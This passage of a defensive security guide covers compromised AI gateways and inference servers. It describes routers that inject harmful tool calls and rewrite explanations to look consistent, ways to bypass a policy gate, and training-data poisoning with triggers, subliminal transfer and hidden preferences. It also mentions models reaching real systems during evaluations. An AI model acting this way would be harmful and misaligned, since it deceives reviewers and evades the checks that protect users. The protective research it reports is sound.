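The researchers also planted canary credentials, which exist only to reveal that someone has used them. In the tests of 17 of the free routers, someone used the planted Amazon cloud credentials, and in the test of one router, someone drained a planted Ethereum wallet holding less than $50. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) points out that a request may pass through several routers in a row, so the thief wasn't necessarily the operator of the tested router.

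#### What the study means for a company's own gateway

Like these routers, a company's AI gateway handles every request and answer as readable text. Xie, Wu and colleagues explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) that an agent can't tell whether such a proxy has returned the provider's answer or a substitute. An intruder who takes over the shop's gateway can therefore do everything the nine routers did.

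The study can't show how often that happens. Nine of the 428 routers were bad, about 2%, but they came from a gray market where some operators probably set out to cheat. An internal gateway becomes malicious only if someone breaks into it, and the likelihood of that depends on its flaws and exposure. The researchers left out enterprise deployments. Even for paid routers on these marketplaces, one bad router in 28 is compatible with a true share from about 0.1% to 18%, and that range assumes a random sample, which this wasn't.

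But company-run gateways have been compromised too. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026 that harvested credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* says the code had access to every request and response on affected systems. It could have rewritten tool calls, but neither account reports that it did.

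#### Whether the altered calls would run

Liu and colleagues built a malicious router and connected it to four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex. Altered commands arrived in a valid format every time, and commands with a swapped software package did so 99.6% of the time. These results show that the agents could read the altered calls, but a permission prompt might still have stopped the calls from running.

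Fu and colleagues tested 400 malicious samples on Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, and followed the calls to the end. None of the four stopped the attack without extra protection. In some tests the router only added a harmful tool call to the genuine answer. In others it also rewrote the accompanying explanation to match the call, so that the response would look consistent to a person reading along.

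#### Defenses on the receiving side

Liu and colleagues tested three defenses that a user can install without the provider's help. A policy gate blocks commands that download from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. A log records requests and responses for later investigation, using about 1.26 KB per entry, but it doesn't block anything.

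| Defense | Altered commands | Swapped packages | Attacks behind a trigger | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |

These figures come from synthetic examples, not from the 428 routers. The gate had a perfect score in the first test, but in a second test, attackers who knew about it got past it every time. They put their program on a permitted domain or had a harmless-looking command run a file that was already in place.

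For an agent that runs 1,000 harmless commands a day, the gate would raise about 10 false alarms and the screening about 67. When limited to a 1% false-alarm rate, the screening caught 43.5% of altered commands and almost no swapped packages. The gate is the better choice, mainly because its list of packages also prevents honest mistakes.

None of these defenses can prove that the model wrote the tool call. A provider's signature could prove this, but Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signs tool calls. Xie and colleagues instead used attestation for the part of the gateway that handles readable text, which is 851 lines of code. This blocked all four kinds of attack in their tests and added about 6 milliseconds per request. But the protected code only forwards text, so it can't convert formats or remove personal details. It would also pass on a false answer from a compromised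 inference server unchanged.

### An answer is not permission to act

The receiving system should treat a model's output as an untrusted request and check it against its own rules and records before acting on it.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues for this approach in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Because a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data, David C argues that the worst case is the same as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. The best protection is therefore ordinary code with fixed rules that limit what those tools can do.

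The argument is even stronger for a compromised inference server, because the intruder can write the answer directly without having to fool the model. Training the model to ignore hostile instructions doesn't prevent this.

David C also recommends that a model processing information from someone have only that person's privileges. The shop's assistant could then see a customer's own orders and ask for a refund, but not browse other accounts. This isn't quite enough if the server may be compromised, because an altered answer to a manager would run with the manager's privileges. So high-risk actions need further checks, whoever is asking.

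#### Narrow permissions and fixed formats

The shop can remove most of the danger by having its refund function accept only an order number, instead of an amount and an account. The application checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, looks up the price and refunds it only once, to the original card. An intruder can no longer turn a 40-euro refund into 400 euros, because the model doesn't supply the amount.

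The intruder can still approve undeserved refunds at the correct price. If the application also caps automatic refunds at 2,000 euros a day, the shop can lose at most that amount a day this way.

A fixed format limits an answer to certain fields and values, such as an order number and one of five reasons. This prevents the answer from carrying a database command or an extra instruction to the next program. However, an attacker can still change 40 to 400, since both are valid numbers. Similarly, the two check digits in an international bank account number catch typing errors, but they don't reveal that an attacker has substituted a criminal's real account number.

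#### Independent records and second models

To check whether a well-formed answer is true, the application has to compare it with data the intruder can't change. A shop, for example, can check an answer about an order against its order database if the inference server can't write to that database. The check doesn't work if the database holds data that the same server extracted, because the answer and the database could contain the same false value.

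Companies sometimes use a second model to review the first one's answers. If both run on the same server, an intruder can alter the answer and then make the reviewer approve it. Moving the reviewer to another server doesn't help if both replies pass through the same compromised gateway. Fu and colleagues found that review by a language model reduced the risk in some settings but didn't prevent the attack.

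A reviewer model is more useful on a separate server, with weights from a trusted source and its own connection to the application. The application should also send the reviewer its own copy of the customer's message, because a reviewer that receives only the altered answer and an invented explanation has little basis for rejecting the answer.

#### Approval, delays and labels

ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six government agencies, recommends human approval where "the cost of error is high". The examples that Cybersecurity Dive quotes include resetting systems and deleting critical records. The guidance also puts reversibility before efficiency, which seems right for actions a company can't undo, such as payments.

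The approval screen should show the exact action and the relevant facts from the company's records. If it shows the model's summary instead, the intruder controls what the approver sees. The approval should cover only the values shown, so that changing the amount later requires a new approval. People who approve 200 harmless requests a day soon stop reading them, so the company should reserve approval for the few actions that could do serious harm.

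A delay gives the company time to cancel an action. The shop could hold refunds above 100 euros for a day, or keep deleted records in a recycle bin for a month. But a delay only postpones the loss unless someone checks for problems in the meantime.

A provenance label records where a piece of data came from. For model output, it should include the server, the model version, the request and the time. If the company later learns that one server was compromised from March 3 to March 9, it can find every record that server produced that week. As with the record of answers, the application, not the inference server, should write the label. The label has to stay with the data when another program copies that data.

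### Ten altered invoices a day

Suppose a company uses a model to read 10,000 invoices a day. The model extracts the supplier, order number, amount and bank account, and the payment software makes payments using whatever details it receives. An intruder on the inference server replaces the bank account in the model's output for 10 invoices each day. The new account numbers are real, so a format check accepts them.

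Staff at the company compare a random 2% of the invoices, or 200 a day, with the originals. Each altered invoice has a 98% chance of escaping review. Over five days 50 invoices are altered, so the chance that staff check at least one of them is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. On average they check one of the 50. If the altered invoices average 3,000 euros and the company pays immediately, it has sent the intruder about 150,000 euros by the end of the fifth day.

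To have a 95% chance of finding the fraud within five days, staff would have to review about 5.8% of invoices, or 580 a day. To have the same chance on the first day, they would have to review about 26%, or 2,600 invoices. If the company waits five days before paying, the 2% review has a 64% chance of finding the fraud before the first altered payment leaves. The delay requires no extra work, though suppliers may not like it.

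Comparing every invoice with a supplier register works much better. The register lists each supplier's confirmed bank account, and the inference server can't change it. The payment software looks up the supplier and holds the payment if the account differs. This stops every payment where a registered supplier's account was changed, so if all ten suppliers are in the register, it stops all ten payments on the first day.

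Some of the held payments will be genuine, because suppliers sometimes change banks. If 20 suppliers a day send invoices with new accounts, staff have 30 payments to investigate, including the 10 altered ones. They should call each supplier on the phone number in the register, not the one on the invoice or in the model's answer. The payment software could also always pay the account in the register and use the extracted number only to raise an alarm.

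The register doesn't protect the company if the intruder is also a registered supplier, because they could change the supplier's name instead of the account and the software would find a match. The company can catch this by comparing the supplier, order number and amount with its own purchase orders. New suppliers have no entry to compare with, so a person should confirm their details before the first payment.

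### When altered answers become training data

Companies often train a new model on an existing model's answers, for example to get a smaller and cheaper one. If an intruder has altered some of those answers, the effects can persist in the new model after the intrusion ends. All the evidence for this comes from experiments in which researchers supplied the harmful data themselves. The investigations of real intrusions at LiteLLM, RAGFlow and Ray installations describe stolen keys, copied data and cryptocurrency mining, but none describes attackers altering answers to influence a later model.

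#### How little harmful data can be enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish to the training text. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 weren't enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

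In fine-tuning, the number of harmful examples also mattered more than their share of the data, and the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning is a later and much smaller stage of training, and the one in which companies most often use model-written answers. An intruder may not need long, since a server that answers 10,000 requests a day produces 250 answers in 36 minutes.

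*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that gibberish is a simple behavior, and that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a behavior closer to data theft in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained command-line agents on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which taught the agents to download and run an attacker's program when they saw a trigger. All later training used clean data.

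The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, ran the program at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic". When the trigger was a string of rare symbols, it did so for only 10.5% of prompts. Ordinary capability tests did not detect the poisoning, since the poisoned models scored 58.5% on average and the clean one 58.3%.

However, 0.1% of this training text is 100 million tokens, while the 250 documents contain about 420,000. Hu and colleagues still saw some attacks succeed at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, but the high success rate required far more.

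Later training can also weaken the effect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), models learned from planted public comments to prefer one answer over another. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, larger models were more vulnerable. One likely reason is that fine-tuning corrects a general preference more easily than a behavior that appears only after a trigger, but the models in the two studies also differed in size and training.

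#### Traits that pass between models

Harmful training examples may look harmless. In a 2025 experiment, a model instructed to love cats wrote only sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers also began to prefer cats. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained an agent to prefer deleting things, had it complete harmless tasks, and discarded every transcript that mentioned deletion. They then trained a second agent on the remaining transcripts. When the second agent's tool calls ran, 33.9% of its sessions ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model. In a simpler test of the agent's first choice, the share of destructive choices ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs.

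Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile. It depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small adapter instead of the whole model, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually weakened or vanished when the test instructions differed from the training instructions. One model that learned to prefer wolves showed that preference in 50.4% of its answers with the original instructions but in only 12.9% with no instructions, close to the 8.9% before training.

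Dang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so their result may not apply to full training. It is still relevant to the shop, which trained an adapter on old complaints and normally reuses the same instructions.

A stronger attack avoids some of these limits. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote short answers to everyday questions while following a hidden instruction to favor, for example, the United Kingdom. The researchers removed every answer that seemed to reveal the preference, but models from other families still picked it up when trained on the rest. None of 11 defenses that filtered or rewrote the data reliably stopped the attack, even when another model paraphrased every answer.

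Here the effect depended on the share of altered data, not the number of altered examples. A set with 2,000 altered answers out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. An intruder who wants to pass on a subtle preference would therefore have to alter much of the training set, whereas a few hundred examples may be enough for a simple trigger.

#### Why an intruder on the server has an advantage

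*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that less than 0.1% of the answers from models poisoned in ordinary ways contained the harmful content. Such models produce it only in response to certain topics or triggers, which people generating training data rarely ask about. However, the researchers could make the content spread by inserting it into otherwise normal training examples.

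An intruder on the inference server can see every request and alter any answer. They don't have to wait for a particular question, so the protection that Liang and colleagues found wouldn't apply. If a company generates its whole training set on one server over a weekend, an intruder who controls the server for that weekend can alter the entire set.

Training data, unlike a refund, doesn't have to be used right away, so the company can first recompute a sample of the answers on a clean server, using its own approved instructions. This should catch a hidden instruction like the one in *Phantom Transfer* even though the answers look harmless, because the approved model would often have chosen different words. A content filter can't make that comparison. If only a few hundred answers in a large set were altered, the company would have to check a much larger sample or generate the data again.

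If the company discovers the intrusion after training, provenance labels show which models were trained on answers from the compromised server. Continuing to train those models on clean data is risky, because Souly and colleagues found that this weakened a planted behavior only slowly. It is safer to go back to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the suspect answers and train again without them.

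## Detecting a compromise and recovering from it

Checking a server's answers can reveal an intruder who changes them, but not one who only copies keys or prompts, because copying doesn't affect the answers. The operator therefore also has to monitor what the server does.

### What normal looks like

An inference server is easier to watch than most machines because it does only a few things. It starts its worker processes, loads a model and then runs the same few programs for weeks. The shop's server contacts only model storage, the gateway's database, the log store and the name service. Its GPUs are mostly idle except when requests come in.

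The operator should record this behavior for a week or two, including at least one restart, because some engines briefly launch a compiler when they start. If that sets off an alarm every time, staff will soon ignore the alarm.

| Departure from normal | Possible innocent cause | What makes it serious |
|---|---|---|
| The engine or gateway starts a shell or download tool | An administrator is repairing something | Nobody was working on the server |
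| A program reads the passwords in the main process's environment | A debugging tool | The engine or gateway started that program |
| The server contacts a new address | An update or a new model source | The contact follows a read of secrets |
| A model, template or startup file changes | A planned release | The checksum matches no approved version |
| The GPUs are busy without matching requests | Model loading or a test | It lasts for hours |

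The operator can check for unauthorized GPU use by comparing the number of tokens the engine generated with the number the gateway recorded. If the engine generated 3 million tokens in a day and the gateway recorded only 2 million, someone may be bypassing the gateway to use the model. An intruder who controls the engine can falsify its count, so it helps to also measure the machine's power use from outside the machine.

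The cryptocurrency miners in the LiteLLM and Kestra intrusions ran on CPUs, so monitoring only the GPUs would have missed them. Microsoft suggests an alarm for when software gains write access to low-level CPU settings. Such miners often do this, and few production servers have a legitimate reason to.

### Weak signals and strong combinations

In its August 2026 guidance, Microsoft warns that a single suspicious event may be routine administration. It gives the highest priority to cases where the gateway process starts another program, that program looks for secrets, and the machine then contacts a bare IP address or a domain that attackers use to confirm that their code has run. Reading the main process's environment variables is the strongest single signal, because in a container they often contain the gateway's keys.

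Microsoft's rules for detecting attackers who search for secrets also combine signals. Words such as "key" and "token" appear in many harmless commands, so one rule requires a text-search tool, a relevant file and a secret-related word in the same command. Microsoft doesn't publish false-alarm rates for any of its rules, and operators will probably need to adjust them.

Combining alarms reduces false positives. Suppose the shop's server, for harmless reasons, starts an unexpected shell once every ten days and contacts a new address once every five. If the two events were unrelated, they would fall in the same ten-minute window about once in 20 years. In practice they coincide more often, because an administrator who opens a shell often downloads a tool too. The company should therefore check its maintenance records when both alarms occur. If nobody was working on the server, the two alarms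 together are reason enough to isolate it.

Some intrusions never start a shell. In the RAGFlow case, the attacker's code ran inside the application's own process, and Microsoft's sensors couldn't identify which part of the application had run it. Monitoring file changes and outgoing connections matters more in such cases. An operator who investigated the RAGFlow server's early connection to the attacker's address might have stopped the intrusion before it did any damage.

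### The malicious LiteLLM packages

In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. LiteLLM is a gateway rather than an inference engine, but other AI software often installs it as a component. The aftermath shows how quickly an attack can spread through stolen credentials.

The attackers started with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran automatically without pinning it to a specific version. On March 19 they put credential-stealing code into the scanner. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that all steps of the build shared one environment, which also held permanent credentials for publishing releases. They believe the altered scanner gave the attackers those credentials.

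On March 24 the attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, without changing LiteLLM's source code. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52, according to *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) by FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the registry and received the first complaint 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when the packages would already have been gone if LiteLLM's figure were right. An operator who searched build records for only a 40-minute window could miss most of the exposure. LiteLLM tells users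 to check everything they installed between 10:39 and 16:00.

The number of victims is probably well below 119,000, since automated builds download the same package repeatedly. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version each time. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected because the image specifies exact versions.

#### What the packages did

The malicious code collected cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys for logging in to other machines, Kubernetes tokens and environment variables. It encrypted this data and sent it to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's own. It also installed a service disguised as a system monitor, which regularly checked for more programs to run. If the code found a usable Kubernetes token, it read the cluster's secrets and tried to install the same service on every machine in the cluster.

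According to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), the malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran when an application used LiteLLM's proxy module. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file, litellm_init.pth, so its code ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. The code may not have run on a machine that installed 1.82.7 but never used the module, but Datadog advises against assuming this without proof.

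FutureSearch found the attack because of a bug in the malware. The startup file launched a new Python program, which read the startup file and launched another, until an engineer's machine crashed. Without that bug, the packages might have stayed up much longer. A plugin in the Cursor code editor had brought in LiteLLM without the engineer choosing to install it.

#### Why a clean version doesn't end it

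Wiz's *Tracking TeamPCP*, which follows the group behind the attacks, reports that someone began testing credentials within hours of their theft through Trivy. Intruders were exploring some victims' Amazon cloud accounts as little as 24 hours after the theft. They then ran commands in containers, copied code repositories and took data from storage. These findings cover the whole campaign, so they don't show how quickly anyone used the LiteLLM victims' credentials. Wiz also can't rule out that the group passed credentials to others.

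If an operator noticed the malicious version on March 25 and installed a clean one, the stolen keys would still work and the fake monitoring service would still be running, possibly on other machines in the cluster too. FutureSearch also warns that package managers may reinstall the malicious version from their local caches. Datadog therefore tells victims to revoke every credential the affected program could reach, rebuild critical systems and check any software they published from exposed machines. LiteLLM itself began distributing malware because its build system ran software from an earlier victim, and on March 27 the campaign reached another PyPI package, Telnyx.

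### Isolate the server, then copy the evidence

When the shop has good reason to think an intruder is on its inference server, it should first cut the server's connections at the network, not from inside the machine. Some network rules block only new connections, so someone needs to confirm that the old ones have closed. The shop should also stop its applications from acting on the server's answers, including any waiting in a queue.

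The operator should leave the server switched on, because its memory may hold the only copy of the attacker's code and turning off the power would erase it. Kubernetes can cause the same loss by restarting the server if isolation makes it fail its health check. The operator should therefore turn off automatic restarts for that server before isolating it, if this takes only seconds.

Shutting off the power makes sense if the intruder is destroying data. Datadog describes a script from the same campaign that deleted all files on machines whose time zone or language settings suggested they were in Iran.

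The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, recommends making forensic copies before containing an incident. For a server whose answers trigger payments, however, it is better to isolate first. Copying 1 TB of memory over a 10 Gbit/s connection takes at least 13 minutes, while blocking the network takes seconds. Blocking also leaves the memory in place, so it still meets CoSAI's aim of containing the incident without destroying evidence.

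An ordinary copy of a server's memory includes customers' prompts and working passwords, so it needs as much protection as the server did. It doesn't include the GPU's memory, where altered weights might be.

The company should also save logs from the gateway, the outgoing proxy, the cloud account and the orchestrator, and suspend automatic deletion. The shop normally deletes the text of prompts after a week, but it may need that text to check old answers. Wiz saw attackers delete the logs of automated jobs they had run on GitHub, so it helps to keep copies on a separate system. Some of the most useful logs, such as records of who read files in cloud storage, are off by default and must be turned on before an incident.

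AI tools can help search this material. FutureSearch's engineer used Claude Code to find the cause of the crash. But the logs contain text written by the attacker, which might include instructions aimed at the tool. CoSAI suggests running such tools in an isolated environment.

### Shut the intruder out at once, or watch first?

Investigators sometimes watch an intruder for a while before acting, because this can show which machines the intruder uses and which credentials they have. If the intruder has a second way in, closing the first may only prompt them to use the other.

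Watching an intruder before shutting them out is unusually risky on an inference server. The shop sends 10,000 answers a day, so each hour of observation adds about 417 answers that the intruder could have changed, including about eight refunds. The intruder could also read every prompt sent in that hour. Copying a password takes a fraction of a second, so the most serious theft may be over before observation begins.

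In *AI Autopsy*, Williams (2026) interviews Conor Sherman of the security company Sysdig about the LiteLLM attack. Sherman argues that the first hour should go to containment, control of outgoing traffic and changing credentials. This seems the right default. Even so, the company can often learn much of what it wants to know by sending customers to a clean server and leaving the suspect one running with no real data and no outbound network access. An intruder may notice that the customers have gone, but by then they can't do much about it.

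A company can reasonably keep a compromised server running briefly to observe it if the applications hold back every consequential action, the server's credentials don't give access to anything important, and there are strong signs of a second foothold. It should set a time limit, perhaps 30 minutes, and name someone who can end the observation sooner. In CoSAI's example division of duties, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and consults the legal team. A company should assign these duties in advance, because staff handling an incident overnight may not know who is allowed to interrupt customer service.

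### Revoking, rebuilding and reconnecting

The company should revoke every credential on the server's reach map, even without evidence that the intruder took it. Datadog would start with those that can publish code, control build systems, read shared secrets or create new machines, since each lets an attacker gain further access. If the server signed its answers, the company must also revoke its signing key.

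Revoking a key doesn't remove anything the intruder created with it, so the company should look for new accounts, new keys and unfamiliar programs in every system the old credentials could reach. Wiz suggests searching for keys used from an unfamiliar network and for tokens used to read many secrets or files in a short time. The company should give new credentials only to the rebuilt server.

The old server needs to be rebuilt, because an administrator who only cleans it could miss something the attacker left behind. In the LiteLLM intrusion that Microsoft investigated, the attacker added an SSH key and scheduled tasks, gave malicious programs the names of normal system services, and marked some files so that ordinary deletion would fail. If the attacker might have escaped from the container, the host needs to be rebuilt too.

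The new server should use signed model files and a container image from before the earliest possible date of the intrusion, with the original flaw fixed. A backup from the day before the alarm may already contain the attacker's changes. The old compiled code and KV cache should not be restored, since an intruder could have altered both.

LiteLLM's developers checked their old releases by calculating a checksum for each published file, searching the file for known signs of the attack and comparing its contents with the source code. Anyone rebuilding a server should also install packages from a lock file, which lists the exact version and checksum of each one. PyPI also suggests refusing releases less than three days old. That delay would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM versions, but it would also hold back urgent security patches, so those need an exception.

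CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, each with approval and closer monitoring. The shop could first connect the new server to model storage and run its test prompts. It could then send the server 5% of customers' questions with refunds turned off, recompute the answers, and connect the server to the database and log store. It should turn refunds back on last, after perhaps a day without unexplained differences.

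### The period of doubt

Many response plans end at this point, when the service is running again. But the old server's answers are still in databases, invoices and training sets, and nobody knows which are false.

The company needs to define a period of doubt, running from the last moment it can show the server was clean until other systems stopped using the server's answers. The first alarm is usually the wrong starting point because it shows only when somebody noticed the compromise.

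Later evidence can shorten the period only if it would have revealed an earlier intrusion. For example, a complete log of outgoing connections might show when an intruder first sent data to an outside address, but not when they began to change answers, because altered answers leave by the normal route.

The next job is to find every consumer of the answers. The reach map lists what the server could contact, whereas this list runs the other way and covers everything that relied on what the server sent. Provenance labels make it much easier to compile. Some consumers are easy to miss:

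- A gateway that caches answers may keep giving customers an altered one after the company has replaced the server.
- A conversation usually includes the model's earlier replies, so a clean model may build on a false statement from the old server. CoSAI recommends purging conversation history when a system with memory has been attacked.
- Another model may have summarized the answer, leaving a false fact under a different server's label.

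The company should decide how to handle each answer based on the damage it could cause and how easily it can be replaced. It should recompute answers that led to payments or other important decisions. If it no longer has the original prompt, a person has to compare the answer with independent records, such as the order itself. The company can withdraw answers that are easy to produce again without checking them.

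### An example: 54 hours of answers

Suppose the shop starts its server from verified files at 08:00 on Monday. At 13:00 on Wednesday the engine launches a shell and contacts an unknown address. The company isolates the server at 14:00, stops all refunds and clears the gateway's cache. The period of doubt is 54 hours, during which the server sent 22,500 answers.

At 18:00 the security team finds an earlier connection to the same address in the proxy's log, made at 20:00 on Tuesday. The intruder was therefore active for at least the last 18 hours, which cover 7,500 answers. The team checks these first but keeps the other 15,000 on the list, since the intruder may have got in earlier without contacting that address.

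| Use of the answers | In 54 hours | In the last 18 hours | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund decisions | 450 | 150 | Holds unpaid refunds and recomputes every decision |
| Delivery addresses saved in the order database | 900 | 300 | Compares each one with the customer's own message |
| Examples saved for training | 1,200 | 400 | Withdraws them all and generates new ones |
| Ordinary replies | 19,950 | 6,650 | Recomputes them after the refunds |
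| Total | 22,500 | 7,500 | |

The order database has also copied each address to the warehouse and invoicing programs. That adds 1,800 records, which the company has to correct wherever the address is wrong. It should start with parcels that haven't left yet.

The company has 20,400 answers to recompute. Based on Rinberg and colleagues' figures, a clean server can check finished text at least three times as fast as the old one wrote it, so the job will take at most 18 hours on the same hardware. If it starts at 18:00 on Wednesday, it will finish by noon on Thursday.

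Human review is the slower part. If the comparison wrongly flags 1% of genuine answers, it produces about 204 false alarms, which take staff 17 hours to check at five minutes each. Suppose the intruder altered only 12 refunds and the comparison flags all of them. If staff review the flagged refunds first, they will find these 12 and rule out about four false alarms in 80 minutes. If the company had checked only the answers given since the alarm, it would have covered 417 answers and probably missed most of the 12.

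The intruder may have read all 22,500 prompts, and recomputing answers does not help the customers who sent them. Data protection laws set strict reporting deadlines, so the company should call its lawyers on Wednesday rather than wait for Thursday's results.

### What current guidance says about answers already sent

Faulty answers can pile up quickly. Microsoft notes in its advice on AI incidents that a gap in a safety classifier can lead to thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first one. A company may also be held responsible for what its system told people. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), from the security nonprofit OWASP, cites a Canadian tribunal's order that Air Canada compensate a customer after its chatbot invented a refund policy. Nobody had attacked that chatbot, but a customer misled by an answer that an attacker altered suffers the same harm.

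Official guidance on AI incidents is still at an early stage. The US standards agency NIST updated its general guidance on security incidents in 2025. In *AI Incident Management*, a presentation to a NIST workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) asked whether that guidance was sufficient for AI. They proposed separate work on attacks against AI systems and on harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. An altered refund from a compromised server belongs to both categories. The work on attacks might deal only with the server, and the work on harm might consider only models that fail without an attacker. Neither would then cover the recall of outputs, which the presentation doesn't mention.

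CoSAI's framework is much more detailed. It adapts NIST's guidance to AI systems, with specific steps for chatbots, systems that retrieve documents, and agents. Its response workflow covers rolling back models, removing poisoned data and telling affected users. But the remedies it lists for outputs are filtering and content moderation, which affect future answers. The workflow has no step for finding the systems that acted on earlier answers and correcting what they did.

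The framework calls for most of the records such a step would need, including the time, the full prompt and answer, the model version, any tool calls, and an identifier that links one request across several systems. CoSAI also wants companies to track which user inputs end up in training data, and companies could track model outputs the same way.

OWASP's guide is meant to complement a company's existing procedures. It has separate chapters on attacks against AI systems, supply chains and outside model providers, and its list of warning signs helps to distinguish a misbehaving model from a conventional break-in. OWASP also urges companies to plan for incidents in which the AI system is the source of false or harmful actions. For an operator with no existing procedures, CoSAI's workflow is a good base for the technical response, and OWASP's list is useful for classifying the incident.

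Somebody has to be responsible for the answers the model has already given. CoSAI's example table of duties assigns people to declare the incident, investigate it, take the model offline, communicate with outsiders and write the final report. A company could add a row for recalling outputs and assign it to the people who run the affected applications, because the security team is unlikely to know, for example, that the warehouse keeps its own copy of every address.

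## Testing whether the containment works

The shop's containment depends on dozens of settings, and one mistake could let an intruder get much further than the map shows. To look for such mistakes, the company can authorize testers to start with control of the inference server and see how far they get. They don't have to break in first, so they can spend all their time on what an intruder would do next.

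### Setting up the exercise

The owner of every system involved, including the cloud provider if its terms restrict such tests, should agree to the test in writing. The agreement lists the systems the testers may touch, the dates, and the person who can stop the exercise.

The safest place to run the test is a staging environment, a copy of the production systems that no customer uses. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, spent two weeks using frontier AI models to look for misconfigurations in a staging version of its own research platform. It found several real problems, including one that let attackers impersonate other users. A copy is useful only if its permissions and network rules match the original's, so the company should compare the two before testing. The testers can then repeat a few harmless checks on the real server, such as trying a connection that should fail.

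The testers start with a session inside the server's container, using the same user account and service account as the inference engine. In a second round, they can start from the host, as an intruder would after escaping the container.

The company fills the copy with invented customers, orders and prompts, and uses a large file of random numbers in place of valuable weights. It also plants canary credentials where an intruder would look, such as in a configuration file. Each one opens only an empty decoy system. Invented logs won't contain the passwords that real logs might, so the company has to search the real logs for them separately.

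The copied refund application must not be able to pay anyone. Using test order numbers isn't enough to ensure this, because a copied configuration file may still contain the address of the real payment service. The company should connect the application to a dummy payment service and block the route to the real one. The company should also keep the test answers out of training data.

Network rules should confine the testers to the agreed systems, especially if AI agents do some of the testing. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer, in most cases by basic means such as exposed credentials. A staging server with a working key to the shop's real database could cause the same kind of accident. According to the news site DIGIT,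 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organizations to document what is inside and outside an autonomous agent's scope before they deploy it.

The exercise should stop at once if a tester reaches a system outside the scope, sees real customer data or slows down the live service. It should also stop if anyone finds signs of a genuine intruder, because staff could mistake the intruder's activity for the test.

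Security staff should know that an exercise is coming but not when. One of them should know the timing, so that this person can tell the others it is an exercise if they are about to shut down something important. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that cyber evaluations should include active defenders. RAND is writing about tests of AI models, but the same reasoning applies to a company, which needs to know whether its own staff would notice an intruder.

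After the test, the company removes everything the testers added and revokes their access. RAND saw one AI model save time and money by building on a different model's progress against a target. A forgotten test account could help a real attacker in the same way.

### What counts as a pass

The company should set its thresholds before the exercise, so nobody can adjust them to fit the result. These examples are for the shop's refund assistant and a second server that only drafts product descriptions, which an editor reads before publication.

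| Measure | Refund assistant | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Systems reached | Only the 3 on the map | Only those on the map, none with customer data |
| Copied credentials that work from an outside machine | 0 | None that open customer data |
| Data sent out before an alert | Up to 10 MB | Up to 1 GB |
| Altered test answers accepted | 0 of 300 | Up to 15 of 300 |
| Time from first alert to isolation | 15 minutes | 4 hours |
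| Time from first alert to revoking all credentials | 1 hour | 1 day |

The thresholds differ because the consequences of a wrong answer differ. In 15 minutes the refund assistant sends about 104 answers, about two of which trigger refunds. The shop can tolerate that, but a hospital whose model recommends drug doses might not. A wrong product description does little harm and is easy to correct, so it isn't worth waking anyone at night to isolate the server that writes the descriptions.

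As on the map, a system counts as reached even if the testers chose not to touch it. The testers also copy every credential they find to a machine outside the company's network and try it there. Cloud storage credentials often work from anywhere, so the shop will probably fail this test unless it has restricted them to its own network.

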